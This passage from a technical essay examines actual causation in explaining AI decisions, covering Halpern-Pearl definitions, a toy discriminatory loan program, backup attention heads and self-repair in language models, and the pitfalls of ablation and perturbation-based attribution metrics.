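Neither gender nor credit is a cause of the refusal under the but-for test. If Alice had been a man, she would have had a credit check and failed it, and if she had had good credit, she would still have been refused for being a woman. Changing both gets her the loan, so a joint test counts the pair as a cause but doesn't show which of the two led to the refusal.

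The modified Halpern-Pearl definition lets us hold other variables at their actual values. Alice did not fail a credit check, so F was 0. If we hold F at 0 and change her gender to male, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. Her credit is not a cause, whatever we hold fixed, because L cannot be 1 while G is 0. Her credit is not part of a larger cause either. Any change that gets Alice the loan must include her gender, which is already a cause by itself, so the minimality condition excludes anything added to it.

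Urbaniak and colleagues contrast Alice with Bob, a man with bad credit. The but-for test works for Bob, who would have got the loan with good credit but would still have been refused as a woman. It fails for Alice because of preemption. She had two disqualifying features, and her gender prevented the credit check that would otherwise have led to a refusal.

### A second program with the same outputs

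Substituting the first two equations into the third gives L = min(G, C). The bank lends to men with good credit and to nobody else. Another programmer could get the same result in the opposite order, by looking at credit first and at gender only if the credit is good. Let N = 1 if this program looks up the applicant's gender, and R = 1 if it rejects the applicant at that stage:

N = C

R = min(N, 1 − G)

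L = min(C, 1 − R)

For Alice, N, R and L are all 0. If we hold R at 0 and give her good credit, she gets the loan. Changing her gender doesn't get her the loan, because L cannot be 1 while C is 0. Her credit now caused the refusal, and her gender played no part in it.

| Applicant | Decision of both programs | Cause, gender first | Cause, credit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, bad credit | Refusal | Gender | Credit |
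| Woman, good credit | Refusal | Gender | Gender |
| Man, bad credit | Refusal | Credit | Credit |
| Man, good credit | Loan | Each of the two | Each of the two |

The two programs give the same four decisions, so any score that a tester computes from inputs and outputs alone must be the same for both. For Alice, removing either disqualifying feature alone doesn't change the decision, but removing both does. This is the same pattern as with a fact stated twice, and the Shapley value is again 1/2 for each feature. Urbaniak and colleagues note that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, tends to split the responsibility roughly evenly between gender and credit. An even split is equally wrong for both programs.

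Some researchers require attributions to behave like this. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) lists "implementation invariance" as a property of its attribution method, meaning that two models with identical outputs on every input get identical attributions. The requirement makes sense for some purposes. If Alice wants to know what would have to change for her to get a loan, the answer is the same for both programs. A regulator can see from the outputs alone that neither program ever lends to a woman. But the two programs refused Alice for different reasons, and a method with this property cannot show the difference.

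### Why outputs are not enough

The same limit applies to any model if we describe it only by its inputs and its answer. Suppose the only variables are the features, none of which depends on another, and the answer f(x1, ..., xd). Call a set of features a *flip set* if changing all of them together can change the answer and changing only some of them cannot. Then, under the modified definition, a set of features is an actual cause of the answer exactly when it is a flip set.

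1. Suppose that changing a set of features X, while holding a set W at its actual values, changes the answer. W can contain only other features, because holding the answer itself fixed would stop it from changing.
2. No feature depends on another, so every feature outside X still has its actual value after the change. Holding W fixed just gives its members the values they already have.
3. The answer therefore changes in the same way if W is empty. So X meets condition AC2 exactly when some change to X alone changes the answer.
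4. AC3 requires that no smaller part of X passes the same test. What remains is the definition of a flip set.

Flip sets depend only on f, so two programs that compute the same f have the same flip sets for every input. Alice's flip set is gender and credit together under both programs. It would be the same under a program that checked both features and found each one disqualifying, which is overdetermination. At this level of detail, all these programs have the same structural model, so no definition of cause that works from that model can distinguish preemption from overdetermination.

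Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use the second step of this argument in a proof. They treat a classifier as a layer of pixels and a label, and assume that no pixel influences another. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses the same structure. Chockler and Halpern consider it reasonable to rely on but-for tests under that assumption. They also describe a case where the assumption fails because two pixels are coupled, so that turning on the first turns off the second even if the second has power. Holding the second pixel at "off" then makes a difference. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) accepts the assumption for images but notes that it is not true of tabular data, such as the entries in a loan application.

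### Dependence and production

The standard example of preemption comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect too, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers. People generally agree that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, first describe the case with three variables: ST and BT for the two throws and BS for the shattering, with BS = max(ST, BT). The two throws have identical roles in this model, and the equation would be the same if the rocks had hit simultaneously. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add SH and BH, which record whether each rock hits the intact bottle:

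SH = ST

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

Billy's rock did not hit an intact bottle, so BH was 0. If we hold BH at 0 and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause under the modified definition. Taking away Billy's throw never saves the bottle, because Suzy's rock still hits it. In the bank's procedure, F has the same role as BH.

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that showing which of two candidates was the cause requires a variable whose value depends on which one it was. If two people fired at a murder victim, that variable might be the side where the bullet entered. In Alice's case, it might be a record of whether the bank requested her credit file.

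A more detailed output can serve the same purpose. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes two people who send files to a server, which may keep the first file, the last one or both. If we record only that the server holds a file, the three policies look alike. If we record whose file it holds, the but-for test is enough to identify the cause. Similarly, the bank's refusal letters could include the stage at which each application failed. Alice's letter would then change if we changed her gender, but not if we changed her credit.

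Lee and Bareinboim relate their work to a distinction Hall drew in 2004. *Dependence* means the effect would have been different if the cause had been different. *Production* means the cause transmits its influence to the effect through a chain of intermediate events. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering did not depend on it. Urbaniak and colleagues find that the production criterion also favors gender over credit as the cause in Alice's case, because gender enters the loan equation directly, whereas credit could act only through a failed check, and there was no check.

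The modified definition does less well with switches. Suppose a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a light comes on either way. Most people would say the switch's position didn't cause the light to come on. But under the modified definition, the switch is a cause, because the light stays dark if we hold the unused circuit at "off" and move the switch.

Lee and Bareinboim propose a definition that requires both dependence and production. Every intermediate step must itself be a cause, and the candidate's alternative value must not bring about the effect in the same sense. The definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause but not the switch. For the bank, it again identifies gender as the cause in the first program and credit in the second. In the first program, credit can affect the loan only through F. A man with good credit would get the loan with F = 0, the value F already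 had for Alice, so credit makes no difference through F.

Even this definition needs a sufficiently detailed causal model. In an example from Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007), an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and a backup would have poisoned it if the assassin had not. With A for the assassin's act, B for the backup's and D for the death, the equations are B = 1 − A and D = max(A, B). A switch whose two circuits both light the lamp can have the same equations, yet people judge that the assassin caused the death but that the switch did not cause the lamp to light. No definition that uses only these equations can match both judgements. Lee and Bareinboim accept this and conclude that the difference between preemption and switching has to come from the causal model.

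### Who chooses the variables?

If the verdict depends on which variables are in the model, an analyst might be able to get any verdict by choosing them. Alice's refusal has a joint cause when the only variables are gender, credit and the loan, but gender alone is the cause when K and F are included. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that under the 2005 definition an analyst can keep adding variables one at a time, without changing any relation among the existing ones, so that the verdict on a candidate cause alternates between no and yes forever.

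We can easily construct a case with the bank by adding the variable R = min(C, 1 − G) from the second program to the first. We also stipulate that a woman with good credit gets the loan if R is set to 0. R is otherwise always 1 for such a woman, so the stipulation changes none of the bank's decisions. But if we hold R at its actual value of 0 and give Alice good credit, she now gets the loan, so her credit becomes a cause as well.

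This trick has a good reply when the model describes a computer program. Halpern points out that adding a variable commits the modeler to being able to intervene on it. The first program contains no R to intervene on and no instruction to lend to a woman under any circumstances, so the stipulation is false. More generally, Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but once someone has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. An analyst may leave some of the program's steps out of the model, but may not add steps the program doesn't contain.

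Leaving out steps can still change the verdict, as it did for Alice. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that added detail matters only if it reveals a new path. Adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire makes no difference, but adding SH and BH reveals a path from Suzy's throw to Billy's failure to hit. An analyst has strong reason to accept a verdict that stays the same as more detail is added. Halpern also shows that the endless alternation requires the added variables to take abnormal values. If we ignore scenarios less normal than the actual one, new variables of this kind cannot turn a single feature from a non-cause into a cause. He admits that this result depends on a strong assumption.

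Hitchcock is less concerned about this. He calls the choice of an appropriate model "more a matter of art than science" and allows that it may depend on our purposes. He thinks the equations already describe objectively what would happen under each intervention, and that we need verdicts about particular causes mainly to assign responsibility afterwards.

*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) recommends giving up such verdicts outside simple, everyday cases. Three on-off switches can control a light by 256 possible rules, each with 8 switch settings. That makes 2,048 situations, and intuitions about the "actual causes" may be inconsistent across them. The paper adds that a list of causes reveals less about a function than a table of its inputs and outputs. That is true, but the table cannot show which feature the bank looked at first. The full equations show this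 order, and someone who has them may indeed learn little more from a verdict.

Dyrkolbotn proposes the rule that "preemption requires proof" for people who have less information. A candidate counts as contributing to the outcome unless some variable shows that it was unable to act. Without records of what the bank looked at, both Alice's gender and her credit would count. When the model includes F, the value of F is evidence that her credit did nothing.

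Dyrkolbotn also objects that the modified definition relies on impossible situations. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we have to imagine Billy's accurate rock missing an unbroken bottle, which the equations rule out. The test of Alice's gender likewise involves a man with bad credit who has a credit check and does not fail it, which is impossible under the bank's rules.

### Intermediate variables in a network

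In a neural network, the intermediate variables are the activations, the numbers that each unit passes on. A researcher with access to the network can read any of them or hold it fixed, but none has a label such as "failed the credit check".

Suppose a developer trains a network on the bank's past decisions. The network might learn to check gender first, to check credit first, or to combine them without any order. For example, a single unit that adds G and C and approves the loan if the total exceeds 1.5 reproduces every decision. This unit has no intermediate step, so neither feature preempts the other, and the two together cause Alice's refusal. The three networks would then need different explanations even though their outputs are identical.

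To find out which procedure a network follows, researchers have to match groups of activations to the steps of a simpler program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) proposes a criterion for such a match. There must be some way to translate the network's variables into new ones so that the program correctly describes, in simplified form, the resulting causal structure. Whether a program meets this criterion depends on which translations researchers allow. If they allow very flexible ones, the same network might match both of the bank's programs, and the objection about choosing variables would apply again. Under a related standard in *Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers, 2020), two models with different variables are equivalent if they agree on all the essential causal information that their shared variables can express.

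The number of activations is also a problem. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm typically takes less than a second on random models with 20 variables if each variable depends directly on at most three others. A unit in a large network may depend on thousands. In experiments by Urbaniak and colleagues, an exact search for actual causes failed to finish within an hour at 17 variables. They developed a graded measure, Probabilistic Causal Impact, that relies on sampling instead. In practice, a tester applying the modified definition to a network would have to decide in advance which few groups of activations to hold fixed.

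Dyrkolbotn's objection matters in practice for neural networks. The last equation in the bank's program is equally clear whether or not an applicant like the imaginary man could exist. But a network that receives a new input while some of its activations stay at their old values may enter a state that never occurred in training, and its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it reached its original answer.

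## Attention heads that take over when others are removed

A tester has to examine what happens between the input and the answer to tell preemption from overdetermination in a network. The tests available for this remove parts of the network instead of parts of the input. They have the same problem as removing inputs, because a trained network often has a second component that can do a job when the first is removed.

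### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds something to the list. An *attention head* is a part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position, it weights the tokens so far and adds information from those with high weights. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At the last position, the model converts the final list into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

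*Activation patching* replaces one component's output partway through this computation. The tester runs the model on the original input and on a second input. They then repeat the first run, but substitute the component's output from the second run and let the later layers recompute. If the answer changes, it depended on that component. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists zeros and the component's average output over a dataset as other common replacements.

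### Name movers and their backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other 99.3% of the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

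The researchers patched each head's direct path to the output, using activations from a sentence about three unrelated people. Three heads in late layers contributed most to predicting the correct name. These *name mover heads* attend strongly to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to. In a test on single names, each put the name it received among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

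Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started copying the name. The researchers called the eight most influential ones *backup name mover heads*.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal on their own prompts. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component when components are tested one at a time in the intact model. Their method removes the known heads first, then looks for heads that have become more important. It separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.67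 for the best method that used only the intact model.

### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of a layer's importance. The *total effect* is the change in the answer's logit when the tester replaces the layer's output and lets everything later recompute. The *direct effect* is the change when the tester also holds every other component at its original value. In the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the total effect corresponds to the but-for test, and the direct effect corresponds to a test where W, the set of variables held fixed, contains all the other components.

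In Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer may also disrupt the layers after it. When a middle layer was removed, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, lowered the leading answer's logit less than they normally do. Chinchilla compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random components during training. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout was why GPT-2 learned to compensate.

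Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. Some of the repair happens without another component taking over, because the model divides its final list of numbers by a measure of the list's size before computing logits. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect repairs roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but they warn against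 treating the figure as precise.

Gong and colleagues ran an experiment close to Halpern's test. They removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. By subtraction, that leaves about 1.72, so GPT-2 would still prefer "Mary" on average. With those eight heads frozen, the name movers count as a cause of the logit difference being above 2, but not of it being above zero. Freezing more components might show that they also caused the model to prefer "Mary" in the first place.

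### Does a backup switch on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that compensate for a removed one were already at work before the removal, although the word "backup" suggests that they wait for a failure. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much other components contributed at each step.

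A component that switches on should stay flat and then rise. Most of these followed a straight line instead:

contribution = own part + slope × strength of the main neurons' signal

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three steps predicted two further steps with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On this account, later components were already opposing the main neurons, and removing those neurons ends that opposition. The evidence covers one task, and a smooth nonlinear curve might also fit.

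In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes. These heads contribute less when the name movers' signal is stronger, which is compatible with the positive contribution of 0.57 that Gong and colleagues measured for the intact backups. The name movers would then reduce the backups' contribution without eliminating it, a partial version of Suzy's rock getting to the bottle before Billy's. The comparison doesn't fit a component that suppresses the answer and then suppresses it less after a removal, because Billy's rock never protected the bottle. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both effects in Pythia-410M. When it removed ten heads one at a time, the backups contributed more and the suppression of the answer fell almost to zero.

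The evidence for backup heads is weaker in other models than in GPT-2. Gong and colleagues tested their method on eight models from six other architecture families, using heads that continue repeated sequences. The heads the method selected completed the known mechanism better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next most obvious candidates in only five.

### The boulder and the hiker

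Mueller argues that people who search networks for causes will miss redundant ones if they remove only single components. Mueller also argues that dependence need not pass along a chain. In an example taken from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

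Lewis's 1973 definition uses chains of dependence, so the boulder counts as a cause of the hiker's survival. It doesn't count as one under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, because without the boulder the hiker survives whether we hold the ducking fixed or let it change.

Component A in a network can strongly affect B, which strongly affects the answer, while A also triggers something that cancels B's effect. If researchers keep only the components whose removal changes the answer, they lose A and cannot explain what activates B. Mueller found such a gap in an earlier analysis of Pythia-70M, where a component that continues number sequences had no identified causes. Measuring effects on that component, instead of on the answer, revealed earlier components that respond to single numbers, then to lists of numbers, then to increasing lists. It also revealed components that respond to citation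 brackets, which may have nothing to do with counting, and keeping every local cause would soon make the explanation unreadable.

### Injecting as well as removing

For redundant causes, Mueller recommends removing sets of components and also *injecting* activations, which means putting a component's active value into a run where it would otherwise be inactive. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work out what each test can find:

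| How two components combine | Remove one from the original run | Restore one in a run where both are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | No change | Answer returns |
| Both are needed (AND) | Answer lost | No change |
| Their effects add up | Partial fall | Partial rise |

Restoring a component's original output should also separate preemption from overdetermination, at least in the ideal case. If two components were both active and each was enough to produce the answer, restoring either output brings the answer back. If one was a fully dormant backup, restoring its output has no effect, because that output contributed nothing originally.

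In 2024, Mueller conceded that researchers had found preemption in language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Chen and colleagues have since come closest to finding it. In GPT-2 small, they identified groups of connections that mattered when restored, although removing one connection from a group barely changed the output. The connections in a group almost always came from heads with the same function. But Chen and colleagues describe these groups as backup paths, and they identified them from effects over a whole task. They did not show that, for any particular sentence, two paths were both active and each would have been enough for the answer, so simultaneous overdetermination remains likely but unproven.

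Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports a result that is easy to confuse with overdetermination. Three small models answered two-step questions, such as one that requires identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before reaching the answer "Scar". Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and gave them the values they take when the model is asked only for the main character. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, "Simba". In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change the answer alone. Each group was therefore a but-for cause of the original answer, like the link and the word "prize" in the spam filter. If the two groups had overdetermined the answer, changing only one of them would have made no difference.

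Testing every subset is possible for 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets, but not for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which have about 2 × 10^43. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead train a ranking of components so that the top k preserve the answer as well as possible, for every k at once. Their method leads a public benchmark for locating such mechanisms, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a small set can preserve the answer with only one of two redundant paths. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a minimal example, a network that copies its input to A and B and outputs 1 if either is 1. A alone reproduces every output, and so does B, so finding the smallest sufficient set cannot show that the network uses both.

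### Do partial causes still show?

Mueller considers the objection that these puzzles arise only with all-or-nothing causes. On this view, effects in a network are continuous and often add up, so removing any one of several causes should have a measurable effect.

Much of the evidence fits this. Yavuz measured all 4,096 neuron subsets for each question, and the sum of the single-neuron effects typically explained 84–90% of the variation. Only 22 of 2,112 neuron pairs were clearly non-additive. Chen and colleagues found that additive connections contributed far more to the output than the other two kinds. Rushing and Nanda add that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter much more than the rest, so these should still stand out.

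Yavuz's test is biased, however, because all 12 neurons were chosen for their measured or estimated effect when changed alone. A neuron whose effect another one masks would probably not have been among them. Mueller also points out that two neurons can saturate a third, leaving each with a tiny marginal effect, and that researchers usually discard components whose effects fall below a cut-off. A partial effect can show that a component mattered but badly understate how much. The name movers' effect was only 5% of the logit difference, although these heads were doing most of the copying.

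### From heads back to words

Neither a head's attention to a word nor the ability to decode the word from the activations shows that the model used it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare decoding to throwing block letters into a pond and reconstructing the word from the ripples, which would not show that the pond does anything with the word.

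Interventions give better evidence. Wang and colleagues traced "Mary" in the answer to the earlier "Mary", which the name movers copy. They also found heads that detect the repetition of "John" and steer the name movers away from it. If so, repeating "Mary" should make the model more likely to choose the wrong name. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When they added an extra "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time.

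The backup heads matter less for judging which word drove the answer than for judging which head did. Several of them also read "Mary", so the same word can be the source whichever head copies it. But a component can affect an answer without carrying any information from a particular word. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about *other* capitals changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question.

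If a document states a fact twice, a tester could try to find which copy the model used by patching what the answer-writing heads read from each copy while holding the other heads at their original values. The tester would first need to know which heads write the answer, and the map by Wang and colleagues covers only one sentence pattern in one small model. The map includes 26 heads and reproduces 87% of the logit difference, but under the hardest set of removals its predictions were off by as much as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. Holding heads fixed also brings back the problem of impossible states, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair is only a side effect of such states.

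## Deleted words and blanked-out pixels

Editing an input, like holding part of a network fixed, can put the network into a state that never occurred in training. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out patches away from the tumor, the label changes to "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible.

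A but-for test would count the covered patches as causes of the diagnosis. But the classifier had never received a scan with black squares, and its answer to one may have little to do with what the squares covered. Likewise, if deleting a word changes a model's answer, the reason may be the missing word or the strangeness of the remaining text. Researchers call such inputs *off-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data.

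As the masks grew, the classifier's predictions shifted toward "healthy", even when the masks avoided the central patches where tumors are most likely. Sridhar and colleagues measure this *missingness bias* by comparing how often a model picks each class on clean and on masked inputs. The measure has a flaw, because it would also count a radiologist as biased for always guessing the most common diagnosis, even if so little of each scan were visible that this was the best strategy. But that reasoning doesn't justify the same guess on scans where the tumor is still visible.

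### One word and six replacements

Suppose a simple model gives each word a weight, averages the weights in a review and outputs "positive" if the average is above 0. Let the weights in "slow but moving film" be −1 for "slow", 3 for "moving" and 0 for the other two words. The average is 2/4 = 0.5, so the answer is "positive".

| What replaces "moving" | Its weight | New average | Answer | Does "moving" pass the but-for test? |
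|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the text closes up) | none | −0.33 | Negative | Yes |
| A blank with every value at zero | 0 | −0.25 | Negative | Yes |
| A mask token absent from training | 2 | 0.25 | Positive | No |
| The average word in the training reviews | 0.6 | −0.10 | Negative | Yes |
| "short" | −1 | −0.50 | Negative | Yes |
| "lovely" | 3 | 0.50 | Positive | No |

Training never adjusted the mask token's weight, so it still has its random starting value. The blank looks neutral only because we know that a weight of zero adds nothing in this model. In an image, a zero is a black pixel, which may mean something. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) warns that zeros and averages can add artificial information to a model's input, such as uniform black or gray dots, while blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes. The two ordinary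 words don't make the sentence strange, but each adds evidence of its own.

### A question cut down to "did"

A model can also keep its answer on a strange input when one would expect the answer to change. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This reduced one question about a passage on Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to "did". The model still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The sufficiency score of "did" is therefore 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the score of 0 that the full question would get.

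A more thorough search for short inputs cut the reading-comprehension questions to 2.3 words on average. People scored about 81 out of 100 on the full questions and 32 on the reduced ones. They preferred the reduced questions to randomly shortened ones about half the time.

Another passage says where two football teams practiced, and the question asks where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl. The first word deleted from the question was "Broncos", and without it a reader can't tell which team the question is about. The model kept giving the right answer with a confidence of about 0.9. Feng and colleagues argue that a low importance score for "Broncos" is correct here, and that the model is at fault for neglecting the word.

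That conclusion assumes that the model treated the full question the same way as the fragment. The model might instead have used "Broncos" in the full question and answered the fragment confidently because it had never learned to be unsure about fragments. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, and they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. The reading-comprehension questions then shrank only to 5.0 words on average, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same (77.4 before, 78.0 after). So the original result depended partly on how training had prepared the model for fragments.

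### Retraining on damaged images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of an accuracy drop occurs because the altered images look unlike the training images. Their image classifier correctly labeled 76.68% of intact photographs, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, so lost information cannot explain the fall to 0.5%.

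In the remove-and-retrain benchmark, or ROAR, the tester replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains new networks and checks how far accuracy falls. By this standard, several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new networks are not the one someone wanted to explain. Their demonstration on artificial data shows how much this matters. Each example had 16 features, all of which carried a shared disturbance, but only four carried the signal. The researchers ranked those four last, the worst possible ranking, and removed features in that order. Accuracy fell early without retraining but held with retraining until the other 12 features were gone, which they count as a success for retraining.

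But the original model was using those 12 features. They contain the disturbance without the signal, so a least-squares model gives them weights that help subtract the disturbance from the other four. Removing them without retraining hurt the model, which correctly showed that it relied on them. Retraining shows whether some model could perform well without them.

*GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more of an indicator of a dataset's key features. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an attribution always marks the outline of a bird, for example, the gaps will be bird-shaped. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR also has a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution is.

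### Testing the tests on a network with known causes

We can only tell whether a removal metric is wrong about a particular network if we know what the network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network receives an image with colored patches on a plain background, counts the pixels of each patch color and reports the most common color. Its 17 layers and roughly 675,000 parameters make it similar in size to a small trained network.

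Zhang and colleagues compared versions with and without a simulation of unseen data. The simulation uses extra channels that activate only when the image contains a color outside the programmed set, and then disturb the count through random connections. The researchers then ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the known causes and by three removal metrics. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, where 1 is perfect agreement.

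| Metric | Without the simulation | With the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (restore top-ranked pixels step by step) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (remove them step by step) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compare the summed scores of pixel sets with the effect of removing them) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the simulation, insertion's ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. Even without the simulation, the two rankings agreed only moderately, so unseen colors are not insertion's only problem.

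A very small change in the replacement color can also determine whether an attribution method passes. Integrated gradients and occlusion both compare an image with a reference color. They passed the researchers' accuracy threshold when the reference was the true background, a near-black with red, green and blue values of 20, but failed when it was pure black (all values 0). The network is hand-built and the tests cover only images, so these results don't show how often trained networks behave this badly.

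### Real attributions and random ones

Nobody knows the true causes in a trained network, but a useful metric should at least rate real attributions above random ones. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, checked this for three common edits: deleting pixels, blurring them and replacing them with the average color. They rescaled each metric's results to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the average result for real methods and the result for a random map. With the average color, the distance was 0.22 for the classifier ResNet-50, 0.10 for VGG and 0.07 for AlexNet. With deletion, the distances were 0.26, 0.18 and 0.32. For a vision transformer, a different type of network, the distance was 0.54 with the average color and 0.19 with deletion. These are absolute distances, so they don't show whether the real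 attributions scored better than the random map.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran a similar comparison in *ICE* on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples in the dataset, an edit called retrieval infill. For each edit, they counted how often this preserved the model's answer better than keeping a random set of the same size. A rate of 50% is no better than chance.

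| Attention-based attribution | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, does one sentence follow from another? | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, the same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In the first row, the same attribution is very good under one edit and worse than random under the other. Switching edits moved five of the 28 attention-based comparisons across the 55% threshold that the researchers use for positive evidence. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random, most of them with gradient-based attributions. Results were even worse with replacement tokens. On 100 short film reviews, GPT-2's attention scores had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with an unknown-word token.

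The infill column is not necessarily more accurate. In the paper's example, infilling turns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is about the right length but hardly natural text. Basu and Chakraborty accept that every edit creates inputs the model was not trained on, and they recommend using at least two edits and treating any disagreement between them as real uncertainty. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* more modestly advises comparing scores only when they come from the same edit.

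Comparisons with random edits catch one common error, crediting an attribution for damage that any edit would cause. Basu and Chakraborty also tested steps in written reasoning. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judging sentiment, the raw comprehensiveness score looked excellent at 0.86, but the win rate against random steps was 20%. Because such comparisons correct only for the average damage an edit does, they cannot show whether one particular gap confused the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls these tests unreliable for large language models, partly because edited inputs may contain patterns that the models can exploit.

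### What the repairs measure instead

Cohen and colleagues make the edits look natural by using an image generator to repaint the highest-ranked regions as the class that the classifier considered second most likely. The attribution scores only if the label changes to that class. This increased the distance from random maps to between 0.49 and 0.69 on the three older classifiers. The test shows whether repainting those regions can make the picture show the runner-up. Suppose an attribution for "dog" highlights a patch of lawn. If the generator paints a cat there, the label may change to "cat", although the lawn contributed nothing to "dog". Cohen and colleagues repaint at most half of each image because repainting a larger area often just adds another object, but this can also happen in a smaller area. In a study with 22 participants, people strongly preferred the attributions that this metric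 ranked first, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

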